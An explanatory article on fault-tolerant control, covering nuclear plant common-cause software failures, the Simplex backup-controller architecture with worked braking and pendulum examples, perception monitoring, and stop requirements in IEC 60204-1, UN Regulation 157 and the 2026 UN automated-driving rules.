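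### Reports from nuclear plants

Nuclear operators have to report failures that affect safety, so their records are among the better sources on common-cause software faults. A 2008 study by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, covered US plants from 1987 to 2006. According to the NRC report's summary, 27 of the 49 events in safety-related digital systems involved a defect present in several redundant channels. None disabled a whole safety system. The only software flaw that might have done so was in an automatic self-test. Under certain conditions, it could have blocked the signals that start emergency cooling, though operators could still have started the cooling by hand.

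Equipment without a safety role had weaker separation, often with shared power supplies and communication links. There, 77 of 273 events involved common defects.

More than half of the safety-related events involved a shared defect, yet the redundant system as a whole never failed. A latent bug does no harm until an input triggers it, and engineers keep safety systems simple and test them thoroughly. But these systems also rarely have to act, so a trigger has few chances to appear. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of a common-cause failure is below 0.000005 per demand, the plants would need about 600,000 demands without one.

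Brookhaven National Laboratory found 97 digital failure events in reports from 2005 to 2016 and classed 18 as potential or confirmed common-cause failures. Some of those 18 only had the potential to affect several channels, so 18 out of 97 (19%) is not an estimate of beta.

Liu and Ma continued the search to 2023. Among 1,580 reports to the regulator, they confirmed 43 digital events, 23 related to hardware and 20 to software. Nine of the software events came from errors in design or modelling, five from wrong logic settings and five from wrong configurations or setpoints. They also examined 636 events from a broader industry database going back to 1997. Hardware was involved in 489 and software in 178, and some involved both. Of the software events, 109 had no known cause in the database.

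These counts do not yield a beta factor for software. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, conclude that the data can't yet support routine reliability estimates for digital components. The databases don't consistently record how many devices are in service, how long they have run or how often they have had to act.

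Grosvenor and colleagues cite Liu and Ma's report for the claim that operating experience shows software faults to be the dominant common-cause concern. The report does call them the predominant concern, but it takes this from 2009 guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is a reasonable engineering judgement, and the new event counts are not evidence for or against it.

Liu and colleagues also distinguish redundant channels failing together, which β describes, from a single digital failure that affects several pumps, valves or functions because they depend on the same computer. People often call both problems by the same name. Liu and colleagues recommend tracing the shared connections explicitly in the plant's risk model, since a beta factor would hide them.

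### Errors that the formulas leave out

Engineers and risk analysts disagree about whether a design error can have a probability. A worn relay fails at a random moment, so testing many relays gives a failure rate, but a program with a bug fails every time it receives the triggering input, and only then. According to a 2024 EPRI paper that the NRC report discusses, engineers generally hold that such errors can't be quantified and that data from other designs don't apply. Risk analysts are more willing to estimate their probability from models and expert judgement.

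Both are partly right. The chance of encountering the trigger is a real quantity, but it depends on how people use the system as well as on the program. The same car software may have a different failure probability in Arizona than in Norway.

The EPRI paper proposes a common-cause factor of 5% for digital components, the same value as in the example above. This value applies only once a plant has justified that it has properly dealt with systematic errors, meaning those built into the design, so it is not evidence that the software is sound.

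Very small calculated probabilities are suspect for the same reason. The strictest grade in IEC 61508 for systems that rarely have to act covers failure probabilities from 0.00001 to 0.0001 per demand. The figure of 0.00000003 for independent two-out-of-three voting is over 300 times smaller than the lower end of that range. Even a one-in-100,000 chance that the design contains an error which blocks the trip when it is needed would far exceed the calculated probability.

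Some of these errors arise before anyone writes a program. A European review of nuclear events from 2013 to 2018, also in the NRC report, selected 25 for detailed study and traced about 35% to the design phase and 16% to the requirements. Design diversity offers little protection against a wrong requirement, because every team works from the same one. Extra computers don't help either if the requirements let a function rely on one sensor, as they did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

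Suppose a self-driving car's specification sets the maximum speed in a bend for a dry road and leaves out ice. Three teams write different programs that all implement the limit correctly. On an icy road, every channel reports that the speed is acceptable, so the voter has no disagreement to detect. Someone has to question the speed limit itself or test the car on ice to find the mistake.

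## Handing control to a simpler backup controller

Comparing several channels does not help when they all make the same mistake. The Simplex architecture instead checks whether a simpler controller could still keep the machine safe after a command has taken effect, without judging whether the command is correct. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

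### Two controllers and a monitor

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose an engineer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program runs first, and it may rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A small verified checker then reads the result once to check that it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct no matter how the fast program behaves.

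A car or an aircraft needs a different check, because often nobody can say whether a particular steering command is correct. Sha argues that a command of unknown quality is safe to carry out if it will leave the machine in a condition that the simple controller can still handle. The monitor rejects any command that might take the machine outside those conditions and allows all others.

A Simplex system therefore has a normal controller, which performs well but is unverified, and a backup controller, which does less but is simple enough to verify. Today the normal controller is often a neural network, and the backup may do no more than brake. The monitor reads the machine's state at short intervals and decides which controller's output reaches the motors. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes the result as a system that has the safety of one algorithm and the features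 of the other.

The unverified part can also be a person. Sha's example is a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. The whole device has to be safe however the patient uses the button. Similarly, Auto GCAS pulls a fighter jet up when its pilot is about to fly it into the ground.

Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. Sha counts the older control laws as simple because engineers understood them well after more than 25 years of use, which is a different kind of evidence from a mathematical proof.

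### The recoverable set and the switching rule

The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup controller can keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. It is smaller than the set of states within those limits. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall five metres away has not yet crashed, but no backup controller can prevent the collision.

At each decision, the monitor computes every state that the machine could reach before the next decision. If they all lie in the recoverable set, the normal controller may continue. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once.

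This rule keeps the machine safe if it starts in the recoverable set. The monitor lets the normal controller continue only if the machine will still be in the set at the next decision, when the backup can still take over in time. Otherwise, the monitor switches while the machine is in the set, where the backup can by definition keep it safe. The same reasoning applies at every later decision. The guarantee holds whatever the normal controller does, even if it is untrained, broken or controlled by an attacker.

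If the monitor receives each command before the motors do, it only has to predict the effect of that command. It still needs this prediction because one bad command could carry the machine out of the recoverable set before the next check, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. They built a Simplex controller for a pendulum balanced upright by a motor, and left the prediction out because time and computing resources were tight. This caused no trouble in their experiments because their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious enough, but the proof no longer holds without the prediction.

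### Braking for an obstacle

The following example uses invented numbers. A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup controller can only brake. Once the monitor has let the normal controller continue, 0.2 seconds pass before the backup could have the brakes fully on. With speed *v* and deceleration *a*, the car needs this much distance:

distance = *v* × 0.2 + *v*² ÷ (2*a*)

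On a dry road the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s², so it needs 4 + 33.3 metres, or about 37. On a wet road they slow it at only 3 m/s², so it needs 4 + 66.7 metres, or about 71.

A monitor set up for a dry road switches to the backup controller when the obstacle is 37 metres away. On a wet road, this is 33 metres too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). The monitor applied its rule correctly and the backup braked as hard as it could, but the recoverable set was for a dry road.

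The designers could assume that the road is always wet. On dry roads, the car would then brake 33 metres earlier than necessary, often in a spurious trip triggered by an obstacle that the normal controller was about to steer around. A better monitor would estimate the road's grip, but the guarantee would then depend on that estimate.

Even 37 metres is slightly too low, because it is the distance for a car that holds its speed during the delay. A faulty normal controller might accelerate the car. If it can do so at 3 m/s², the car reaches 20.6 m/s before the brakes act and needs about 39 metres. The rule refers to every state the machine could reach so that it covers such cases.

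### Ways to find the recoverable set

The braking example needs only one formula because only distance and speed matter. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum has four relevant quantities, two angles and two speeds of rotation, and they affect one another. For such a machine, engineers have to approximate the recoverable set. Overestimating the set is dangerous, while underestimating it is safe but makes the monitor switch earlier than necessary, which limits use of the normal controller.

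One method uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how disturbed the machine is. Its value always falls while the backup is in charge, like the energy of a marble released in a bowl with friction. The marble can't climb higher than where it started, so if the bowl is safe up to a certain height, every starting point below that height is recoverable. For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues used a quadratic formula that gives 0 when the pole is upright and still, scaled so that every state below 1 is recoverable. These states form an ellipsoid around the upright position.

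A simplified version with two quantities and invented limits shows how the check works:

index = (angle ÷ 10)² + (speed ÷ 50)²

Here the angle is in degrees from upright and the speed in degrees per second. A pole at 6 degrees moving at 30 degrees per second has an index of 0.72 and is recoverable. At 9 degrees and the same speed, the index is 1.17, so the backup takes over, even though the angle is below its own limit of 10 and the speed is below its limit of 50. Computing the real index took less than half a microsecond on Nesti and colleagues' hardware. However, the true recoverable set rarely has such a regular shape, so the ellipsoid leaves out many states that the backup could handle.

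Barrier functions are less demanding in that the machine doesn't have to settle at any particular point, so the region can take more varied shapes. A barrier function is negative inside the region, zero at its edge and positive outside. If its value can't rise while the backup is in charge, the machine can't leave the region. Yang, Islam and colleagues used such functions to identify a recoverable region and derive the switching condition from it.

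The hard part is finding a barrier function. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, note that the search is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A barrier also does not show how soon the machine will recover, so Adhikary and Dey design backups that combine a barrier with a Lyapunov function that has to fall at a minimum rate. In an invented example, a quadratic Lyapunov function has to fall by about 7.5% per control step to shrink a deviation to 2% of its size in 100 steps.

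The third method, reachability analysis, calculates all the states that the machine could reach from its present one. A monitor that does this at run time only has to account for the current situation, so it can be less cautious than one with a region fixed in advance. But the set of reachable states is usually curved, and the computer has to enclose it in a simpler shape, which adds states that the machine can't reach. More of these are added at every step of the prediction. The calculation can also take longer than the time between two decisions. If it does, the monitor has no proof that continuing is safe and has to switch to the backup controller.

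In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) move most of this work to the design stage. Their example is a delivery robot that has to stay within one metre of a planned path. Before the robot drives, they divide the possible bends into narrow ranges of curvature and calculate a recoverable set for each range. While it drives, the monitor estimates how sharply the path ahead bends and accepts only states that are recoverable for all the ranges the robot might meet. Checking one backup design took about 100 minutes on a laptop, and they checked 24. Each decision during driving took 0.03 milliseconds on average and about 4 milliseconds at worst, out of the 50 milliseconds available.

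| Method | Work before use | Work at each decision | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | Moderate for simple machines | Very low | Often leaves out many recoverable states |
| Barrier function | High, and the search may fail | Low | Sets no deadline for recovery on its own |
| Reachability at run time | Low | High | May not finish in time |
| Reachability in advance | High | Low | Covers only conditions that the designers included |

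The ellipsoid is probably good enough for a small machine whose normal controller rarely takes it near the edge of the safe region. The methods that need more computation make sense when switching early would defeat the purpose of having a better controller. A car on varied roads is closer to that case, but it has many more relevant quantities than a pendulum or a path-following robot, and the computation needed for reachability analysis rises steeply with their number.

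### Switching back and forth

If the monitor returned control as soon as the machine was back inside the recoverable set, the normal controller might push it straight out again. The two controllers could then alternate many times a second. This rapid switching, called chattering, wears out motors and makes the motion jerky.

Alternating between controllers can also destabilise a machine that each controller would stabilise alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each controller has its own Lyapunov function, which falls by 10% per step while that controller is in charge. At a switch, the new controller's function can be up to 50% higher than the old one's. If the controllers switch every two steps, the value can change by a factor of 1.5 × 0.9², or about 1.22, from one switch to the next, so it can keep growing. If they switch every four steps, the factor is at most 1.5 × 0.9⁴, or about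 0.98, and the disturbance dies down. A minimum dwell time of four steps would therefore be enough to keep the machine stable.

In a Simplex system, the dwell time can apply only to the backup, because the monitor must be able to interrupt the normal controller in an emergency. Nobody has shown that the normal controller reduces a disturbance at all, so the calculation above applies more directly to a system that switches between several verified backups, such as Adhikary and Dey's.

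Another remedy is to make the condition for giving control back stricter than the condition for taking it away. On the pendulum, the backup takes over when the index reaches 1, but the neural network gets control back only when the index has fallen below 0.1. Jäger and colleagues also wait until the robot has entered a smaller region around its path, with no fixed dwell time. Their monitor can switch between backups during a recovery, but only to one with a shorter worst-case recovery time, which limits the number of switches.

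These rules depend on the state of the machine, not on what is wrong with the normal controller. If a neural network has a lasting fault, the backup can restore the balance, return control and have to take over again moments later. Nesti and colleagues' monitor also checks whether the network's output is fresh, which catches a program that has stopped or fallen behind but not one that sends bad commands on time. A designer could count the takeovers and, for example, keep the backup in charge after the third. If the backup has stopped a car, returning control also raises the questions about rejoining traffic that Kröger and Brettin describe.

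### What the guarantee depends on

The proof holds no matter what the normal controller does, but only if everything else works. Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify: faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, the simple part always runs on time, and it works correctly despite all the faults the designers assumed could occur.

The first two depend on the computer as well as the controllers. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) warn that errors in the operating system and the processor can still affect a verified backup program. They therefore design the protection in hardware and software together. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network and the backup in separate virtual machines on one chip, each with its own share of memory and processor time. An attacker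 who takes over the neural network's virtual machine should not be able to reach the backup, but a failure of the chip would stop both.

The model of the machine can also be wrong, as it was for the wet road. A worn tyre or a broken brake circuit likewise makes the backup weaker than the one the engineers analysed. Nesti and colleagues varied the parameters of their pendulum model by 5% and sampled the edge of their estimated set. They found no state wrongly classed as recoverable, though they acknowledge that sampling can't guarantee there are none.

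Jäger and colleagues found that their robot's monitor needed to predict only one step ahead in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, but much further ahead on the physical robot. They chose the longer prediction by experiment, which is a sensible way to add a margin, but the proof doesn't cover that margin. They suggest including wheel slip and motor delays in the analysis so that the proof could account for them.

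The monitor also works with an estimate of the state. If engineers know how large the error can be, they can allow for it. In the braking example, if the car may be 0.5 m/s faster than measured and the obstacle 2 metres closer, the monitor should switch at about 41 metres on a dry road instead of 37. The error in Jäger and colleagues' estimate of the path's curvature is harder to bound. They average over many points to suppress noise, which can make a sharp bend look gentler than it is, and the monitor may then use the wrong recoverable set.

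No margin of this kind helps if the car does not detect the obstacle at all. The car then calculates the distance to the nearest obstacle as, say, 200 metres when it is really 30. The monitor applies its rule correctly to the wrong distance and leaves the normal controller running, so the backup never brakes. A better braking algorithm in the backup would not help, because the error occurs before the decision to use it.

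This matters most for cars and robots that recognise their surroundings with neural networks. A pendulum controller measures its angles directly with sensors on the joints, but a car has to infer from images or laser reflections that something is in the way. If the same perception system feeds both the normal controller and the monitor, a fault in it can make both fail. Even Nesti and colleagues' second machine, a small rover, uses the same lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, for both the monitor and the neural network it supervises.

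### Extending the monitor to perception

One response is to give the monitor a second way to detect obstacles. *Perception Simplex* (2022) adds a verifiable safety layer that processes lidar data with a conventional geometric algorithm instead of machine learning. The algorithm checks whether an object is present without identifying it. If the layer detects a critically positioned obstacle that the neural network missed, it brings the car to a full stop.

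The advantage of such a simple detector is that engineers can derive what it is certain to find. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe the condition, where *y* is the height of an obstacle, *x* is its distance, and *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm:

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The further away an obstacle is, the taller it has to be for the detector to be certain of finding it. This limits how fast the car can go and still stop in time. If *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres (again, invented values), the detector is certain to find an obstacle 0.7 metres high from 50 metres away. With the braking figures from before, the car can stop within that distance from about 23 m/s on a dry road but only from about 17 m/s on a wet one.

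Bansal and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the sensors and brakes work and obstacles stand still or move away from the car. It therefore does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road or a car that cuts across the lane. They argue that it still covers motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. That argument is fair for a stopped truck or lost cargo, but less convincing for a vehicle that swerves in front of the car and brakes.

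The original version also brakes more often than necessary, because it treats everything in the detector's field of view as if it were in the car's path. Bansal and colleagues reduce this by letting the safety layer use the neural network's estimate of the lane markings. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away. Before overriding a plan, their safety layer can also send the planner the position of the missed obstacle and ask for a new plan, which it then checks.

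Using unverified lane estimates in the safety layer goes against normal certification practice. Bansal and colleagues show that the original guarantee still holds if the lane detector is independent of the obstacle detector, because the guarantee covers only cases where obstacle detection alone has failed. They argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes.

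The paper's formulas show the risk when both detectors fail. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane error alone leads to an unsafe plan, *f*₂ the probability that a missed obstacle leads to one when there is no safety layer, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. The table uses invented values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, respectively.

| Design | Probability of an unsafe plan when both detectors fail | Value |
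|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 0.60 |
| Safety layer without lane estimates | *f*₁ | 0.20 |
| Safety layer with lane estimates | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 0.36 |

How much this matters depends on how often both detectors fail together. In the paper, two functions are independent if neither uses the other's output, directly or through other functions. Under this definition, both may still process the same camera images, so low sun or unusual roadworks could cause both to fail at once. The comparison with brakes is also not entirely reassuring, because brakes have a long service record, while the lane detector is the kind of neural network that the safety layer is meant to guard against.

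Another reply is to look for signs that perception has gone wrong. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) combines sensor checks with checks that the reported positions and speeds are plausible. When a value fails a check, a later stage can assume the worst case. If the speed of the vehicle ahead is doubtful, for example, the car could plan as if that vehicle were stationary. The switching rule can then handle an error that would otherwise have gone undetected as a known uncertainty.

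*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) compares the outputs of different perception modules and uses the pattern of disagreements to identify the faulty module. An earlier paper, *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), shows how to calculate an upper bound on the number of faulty modules such a system can detect. The bound matters because modules that are wrong in the same way do not disagree.

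Perception monitors make mistakes too. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that learns human-readable rules for when perception is untrustworthy, and acknowledges that the monitor's classification is often less than 100% accurate. As a hypothetical example, suppose a car misses a critical obstacle once in 10,000 hours, and its perception monitor catches 95% of these errors but also raises a false alarm every 100 hours. Undetected errors fall to one in 200,000 hours, but the car also switches to its backup unnecessarily about 100 times in every 10,000 hours.

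*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a Simplex layer beneath machines that use large language and vision models. Each perception component would report "unknown" or a degraded status when its observations are missing, inconsistent or too uncertain, instead of passing on its best guess as a fact. The paper is a research agenda and does not settle how a network should recognise such a situation, given that its confidence estimates can be wrong on the same inputs as its predictions.

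A report of "unknown" is useful only if the backup can act on it. When a camera fails, a backup with its own lidar can look for obstacles and brake. Dense fog may blind both sensors, and then the backup can rely only on the stretch of road the car's sensors covered before the fog closed in. The recoverable set has to allow for this in advance by including only speeds low enough for the car to stop within that stretch. Even then, the stop is safe only if nothing moves into the stretch.

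## What standards and regulations require when automation fails

A backup controller must stop a machine safely and in a way that complies with the rules. For factory machines, a standard defines three kinds of stop by what happens to the power. For cars, some rules set numerical limits on time and deceleration, while newer ones require the manufacturer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

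### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts power to its motors immediately, and friction or mechanical brakes bring it to rest. In a category 1 stop, the machine uses its motors to come to a controlled halt, then cuts their power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the motors stay powered afterwards.

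Category 0 suits a small conveyor belt, which stops almost immediately without power. It is also better when the motor drive may be faulty, because a controlled stop would rely on that drive. A heavy grinding wheel needs category 1, because cutting the power first would leave the operator next to a spinning wheel. A hypothetical wheel might coast for 90 seconds without power but stop in 4 seconds when its motor brakes it. Category 2 suits a vertical axis that holds a heavy workpiece between two operations, because the motor keeps the axis exactly in position.

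A category 1 stop fails if the motor doesn't brake, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power after, say, 5 seconds, even if the motor is still turning. In a category 2 stop, the power stays on, so a monitor can cut it if the axis drifts.

The standard allows only category 0 or category 1 emergency stops, both of which end with the power off. Releasing the button must not restart the machine; someone has to give a separate start command.

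These rules are awkward for a robot that falls when its power is cut. A category 2 stop would keep it standing but does not qualify as an emergency stop, so the robot needs a category 1 stop and has to kneel before the timer cuts the power. ISO's robotics committee has been working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, on legs or on wheels. It was still a draft in 2025, so manufacturers had to justify their own solutions in a risk assessment.

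### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157 sets out a timed sequence for a car whose automation can't continue. It covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between opposing traffic. The first version, which took effect in 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in 2023 and allowed automated lane changes.

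The sequence starts with a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand.

| Time since the takeover request | What the car has to do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Warn the driver and keep driving; it may slow down but normally must not stop |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Start the minimal risk manoeuvre and the hazard lights if the driver has not taken over |
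| Until standstill | Slow down, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s² |
| After standstill | Switch the system off, keep the hazard lights on and stay put until the driver moves the car |

The ten seconds are a minimum for the driver's benefit, and experiments on drivers would have to show whether that is long enough. The driver can also take over during the manoeuvre. Once the manoeuvre is complete, the system stays unavailable until someone switches the car off and on again.

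A car that holds 60 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels about 200 metres, 167 before the manoeuvre and 35 during it. At 130 km/h, the same sequence takes about 520 metres and 19 seconds. If the event that will end automated driving is foreseeable, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires the car to send the request early enough to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, that is further ahead than cameras and lidar usually reach, so the car needs a map or a radio message to identify the event in time. For an unforeseen event, the car must send the request as soon as it detects the problem.

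If a crash is two seconds away, the car has to brake or swerve itself, because a takeover request can't prevent the crash. The regulation counts any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, which is separate from the minimal risk manoeuvre.

After a severe failure, the car may start its minimal risk manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting at least ten seconds, and it may brake harder than 4 m/s². The regulation's examples include the loss of the power supply, a brake failure and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The failure of an essential component of the automated system, such as a control computer, can also count as severe, but the failure of a single sensor normally doesn't. A car that loses one camera therefore has to keep driving for at least ten more seconds, unless the driver takes over sooner, so its perception hardware must be at least fail-degraded.

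The sequence depends on a driver who can respond, so the car also has to check that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it has to send a takeover request. The request lasts another ten seconds, so a car could drive for up to 55 seconds after its driver loses consciousness before it begins to stop, covering about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h. The automation is still working during this time, so the delay is much less dangerous than it would be in an ordinary car.

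### Types of stop and who may end them

The ISO standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, ISO 23793-1:2024, classifies stops by which of the car's functions must still work. For a straight stop, the car only needs to brake. It does not steer to follow the lane, so it can leave the lane on a bend before it stops. For an in-lane stop, the car must also be able to steer and detect the lane. To stop on the hard shoulder, it must also find a gap in the traffic and a free place to stop. ISO has been drafting a second part of the standard for that manoeuvre.

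Designers can arrange these types in order as fallbacks, so a car that can no longer change lanes stops in its current lane, and one that can no longer steer brakes in a straight line.

According to Kröger and Brettin, the standard also requires that a person always interact with the system before driving resumes. Factory machines have followed a similar rule for decades, and UN Regulation 157 likewise doesn't allow the car to move off without the driver's input. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), are less strict, since the car's self-checks can be enough.

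The stricter ISO rule protects against a car resuming with a fault its self-check missed, but it can leave a working car waiting in a dangerous place for someone to answer, which the looser rule avoids. The ISO rule is safer if a fault in the self-check can hide the fault that caused the stop, but it only helps if the person has more information than the self-check provides. The EU rules partly address this by requiring the vehicle to give a remote operator a view of its interior and surroundings if that operator is part of the manufacturer's safety concept.

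Germany and Switzerland specify the operator's work in more detail. In both countries, the stranded vehicle proposes manoeuvres, and the operator checks them and accepts one. In Germany, if the vehicle has no proposal and requests one, the operator must suggest a manoeuvre, which the vehicle has to accept before it is carried out. According to Kröger and Brettin, if the automated system can't move the vehicle away in Switzerland, only a driver on site may do so.

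### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, including those in cars without a driver. The rules exist as two nearly identical texts, one for each of two international agreements. Document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139 became Global Technical Regulation No. 26, and document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137 became the draft of UN Regulation No. 185.

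Both texts distinguish between features that need a fallback user (a person who takes over on request) and features that don't. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, explains that a feature that needs a fallback user must check that the person is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' term for a minimal risk condition.

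Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want to tighten the wording on takeovers. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the amendments they submitted for a meeting in October 2026. One would state explicitly that the vehicle must fall back to a stop when too little time remains for a safe handover, or when it has started a handover and could not complete it. Another deals with when a system-initiated handover begins. The adopted text does not clearly define this, so an early notice to get ready might count as the start.

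The same group wants the vehicle to combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and to escalate the warning if the person does not re-engage within an expected time. The vehicle would gradually reduce its control as the person takes over, and could increase it again if the car began to respond unsafely. Any film or game that the car provides only during automated driving would stop when the handover starts. The group also wants to change the test for whether the person is "suitably engaged". The person would have to be positioned to operate the controls and show an appropriate response to the handover, instead of having to touch the steering wheel. This seems a clear improvement, because someone can rest a hand on the wheel without knowing what is happening on the road.

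According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules specify when a vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition, but not how or where. Under the guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with its parking brake on. A vehicle that has left its operational design domain must at least aim for a safe place where traffic rules allow it to stop. SAE International argued in a paper listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that this applies whether or not there is a fallback user.

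The manufacturer therefore has to fill in much of the detail. An amendment from two weeks before the vote, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), concerns the description of how a feature responds to failures. The possible responses include fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems and the removal of some automated functions, and the text lets the manufacturer choose among them. These responses are much the same as the engineering options in the earlier sections.

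A robotaxi that stops in a bad place, such as across a junction, may not count as having failed under the reporting rule. Manufacturers have to report cases in which a vehicle failed to reach a minimal risk condition when it needed one. SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the text requires no report when the vehicle does stop but in an unsafe location, a term the regulation does not define. GlobalAutoRegs lists this as the rationale for SAE's wording of the guidance. In July, the drafters removed provisions about the chosen stopping place from the guidance and postponed the question of stops that contribute to a later collision.

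After a collision, a vehicle without a fallback user must check that its automated system still works before it moves. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* makes an exception when someone needs to move the vehicle before that check is possible. A suitable person may then take control, and a road safety agent may be allowed to drive it manually.

The adopted rules leave many questions about remote staff for later. A British paper for the October meeting distinguishes four tasks that people often confuse: switching off an automated feature remotely, monitoring a fleet, giving information to a vehicle that continues to drive itself, and driving a vehicle remotely. The paper suggests agreeing on definitions first, then possibly adding requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote support does not arrive. That case matters because whatever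 stops a car, such as a power failure, may also cut its radio link.

These questions may stay open for some time. The drafters planned to have the guidance adopted in March 2027, and the group working on amendments has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

### When the rules take effect

Press accounts differ on when the regulation was expected to enter into force. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story, gave a timeframe of "roughly one month". The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) cited an official of the responsible working party who expected January 2027. Neither article gives a separate date for each agreement.

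The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives parties to the 1958 Agreement six months to object to the regulation. Unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties object, which would take 13 objections, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, at about the end of January 2027. A party that objects, or that gives notice that it will not yet apply the regulation, is not bound by it even if it enters into force for others. The "one month" may refer to the sending of this notice, about five weeks after the vote.

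The vote established the global technical regulation under the 1998 Agreement, but did not make it law anywhere. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each party is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A party that can't do so tells the World Forum why.

| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
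|---|---|---|
| Text | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
| Examples of parties | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on parties that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals | A model for national rules, without mutual recognition |
| Takes effect | About the end of January 2027, unless too many parties object | Established on 24 June 2026; binding only once a country adopts it |

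The vote changed little at first for manufacturers in the United States. In May 2026, the country had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview. In July, NHTSA opened a one-year comment period for new voluntary guidance on topics including remote assistance and safety cases.

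### Fixed limits or a safety case

UN Regulation 157 is largely prescriptive, with fixed times and limits for every car. The 2026 rules rely more on the safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale, as Japan's representative explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The system has to meet the standard of a competent and careful human driver.

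In a hypothetical example of part of such an argument, a manufacturer claims that its car can reach the hard shoulder at acceptable risk after its main computer fails. It argues that a second computer with its own power supply keeps a path ready, and that the selector between the two can survive any single fault. Its evidence consists of tests in which engineers disabled the main computer at different speeds, and records of how long stranded cars waited for help. An assessor can then challenge each step, for instance by asking whether both computers share a cooling fan.

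The advantage of fixed limits is that the result does not depend on how well a manufacturer argues. A test laboratory can measure ten seconds and 4 m/s², and should judge every car by the same standard. A safety case needs an assessor who can find flaws in an argument written by people who know the system far better. The manufacturer also chooses many of the numbers in the safety case. If it badly underestimates the risk of crossing traffic to reach the shoulder, its calculation can look convincing and still support the wrong manoeuvre.

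But a limit can only cover what regulators anticipated. A car that waits ten seconds and then brakes gently to a stop in the fast lane can meet the timing and braking limits even if the shoulder was free. The limits also don't transfer well to other vehicles. A driverless shuttle has nobody who could take over within ten seconds, and braking at 4 m/s² could throw its standing passengers to the floor. A safety case requires the manufacturer to look for the dangers of its own vehicle, including those no regulator has listed. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, supported the draft global regulation's preference for performance-based over prescriptive requirements.

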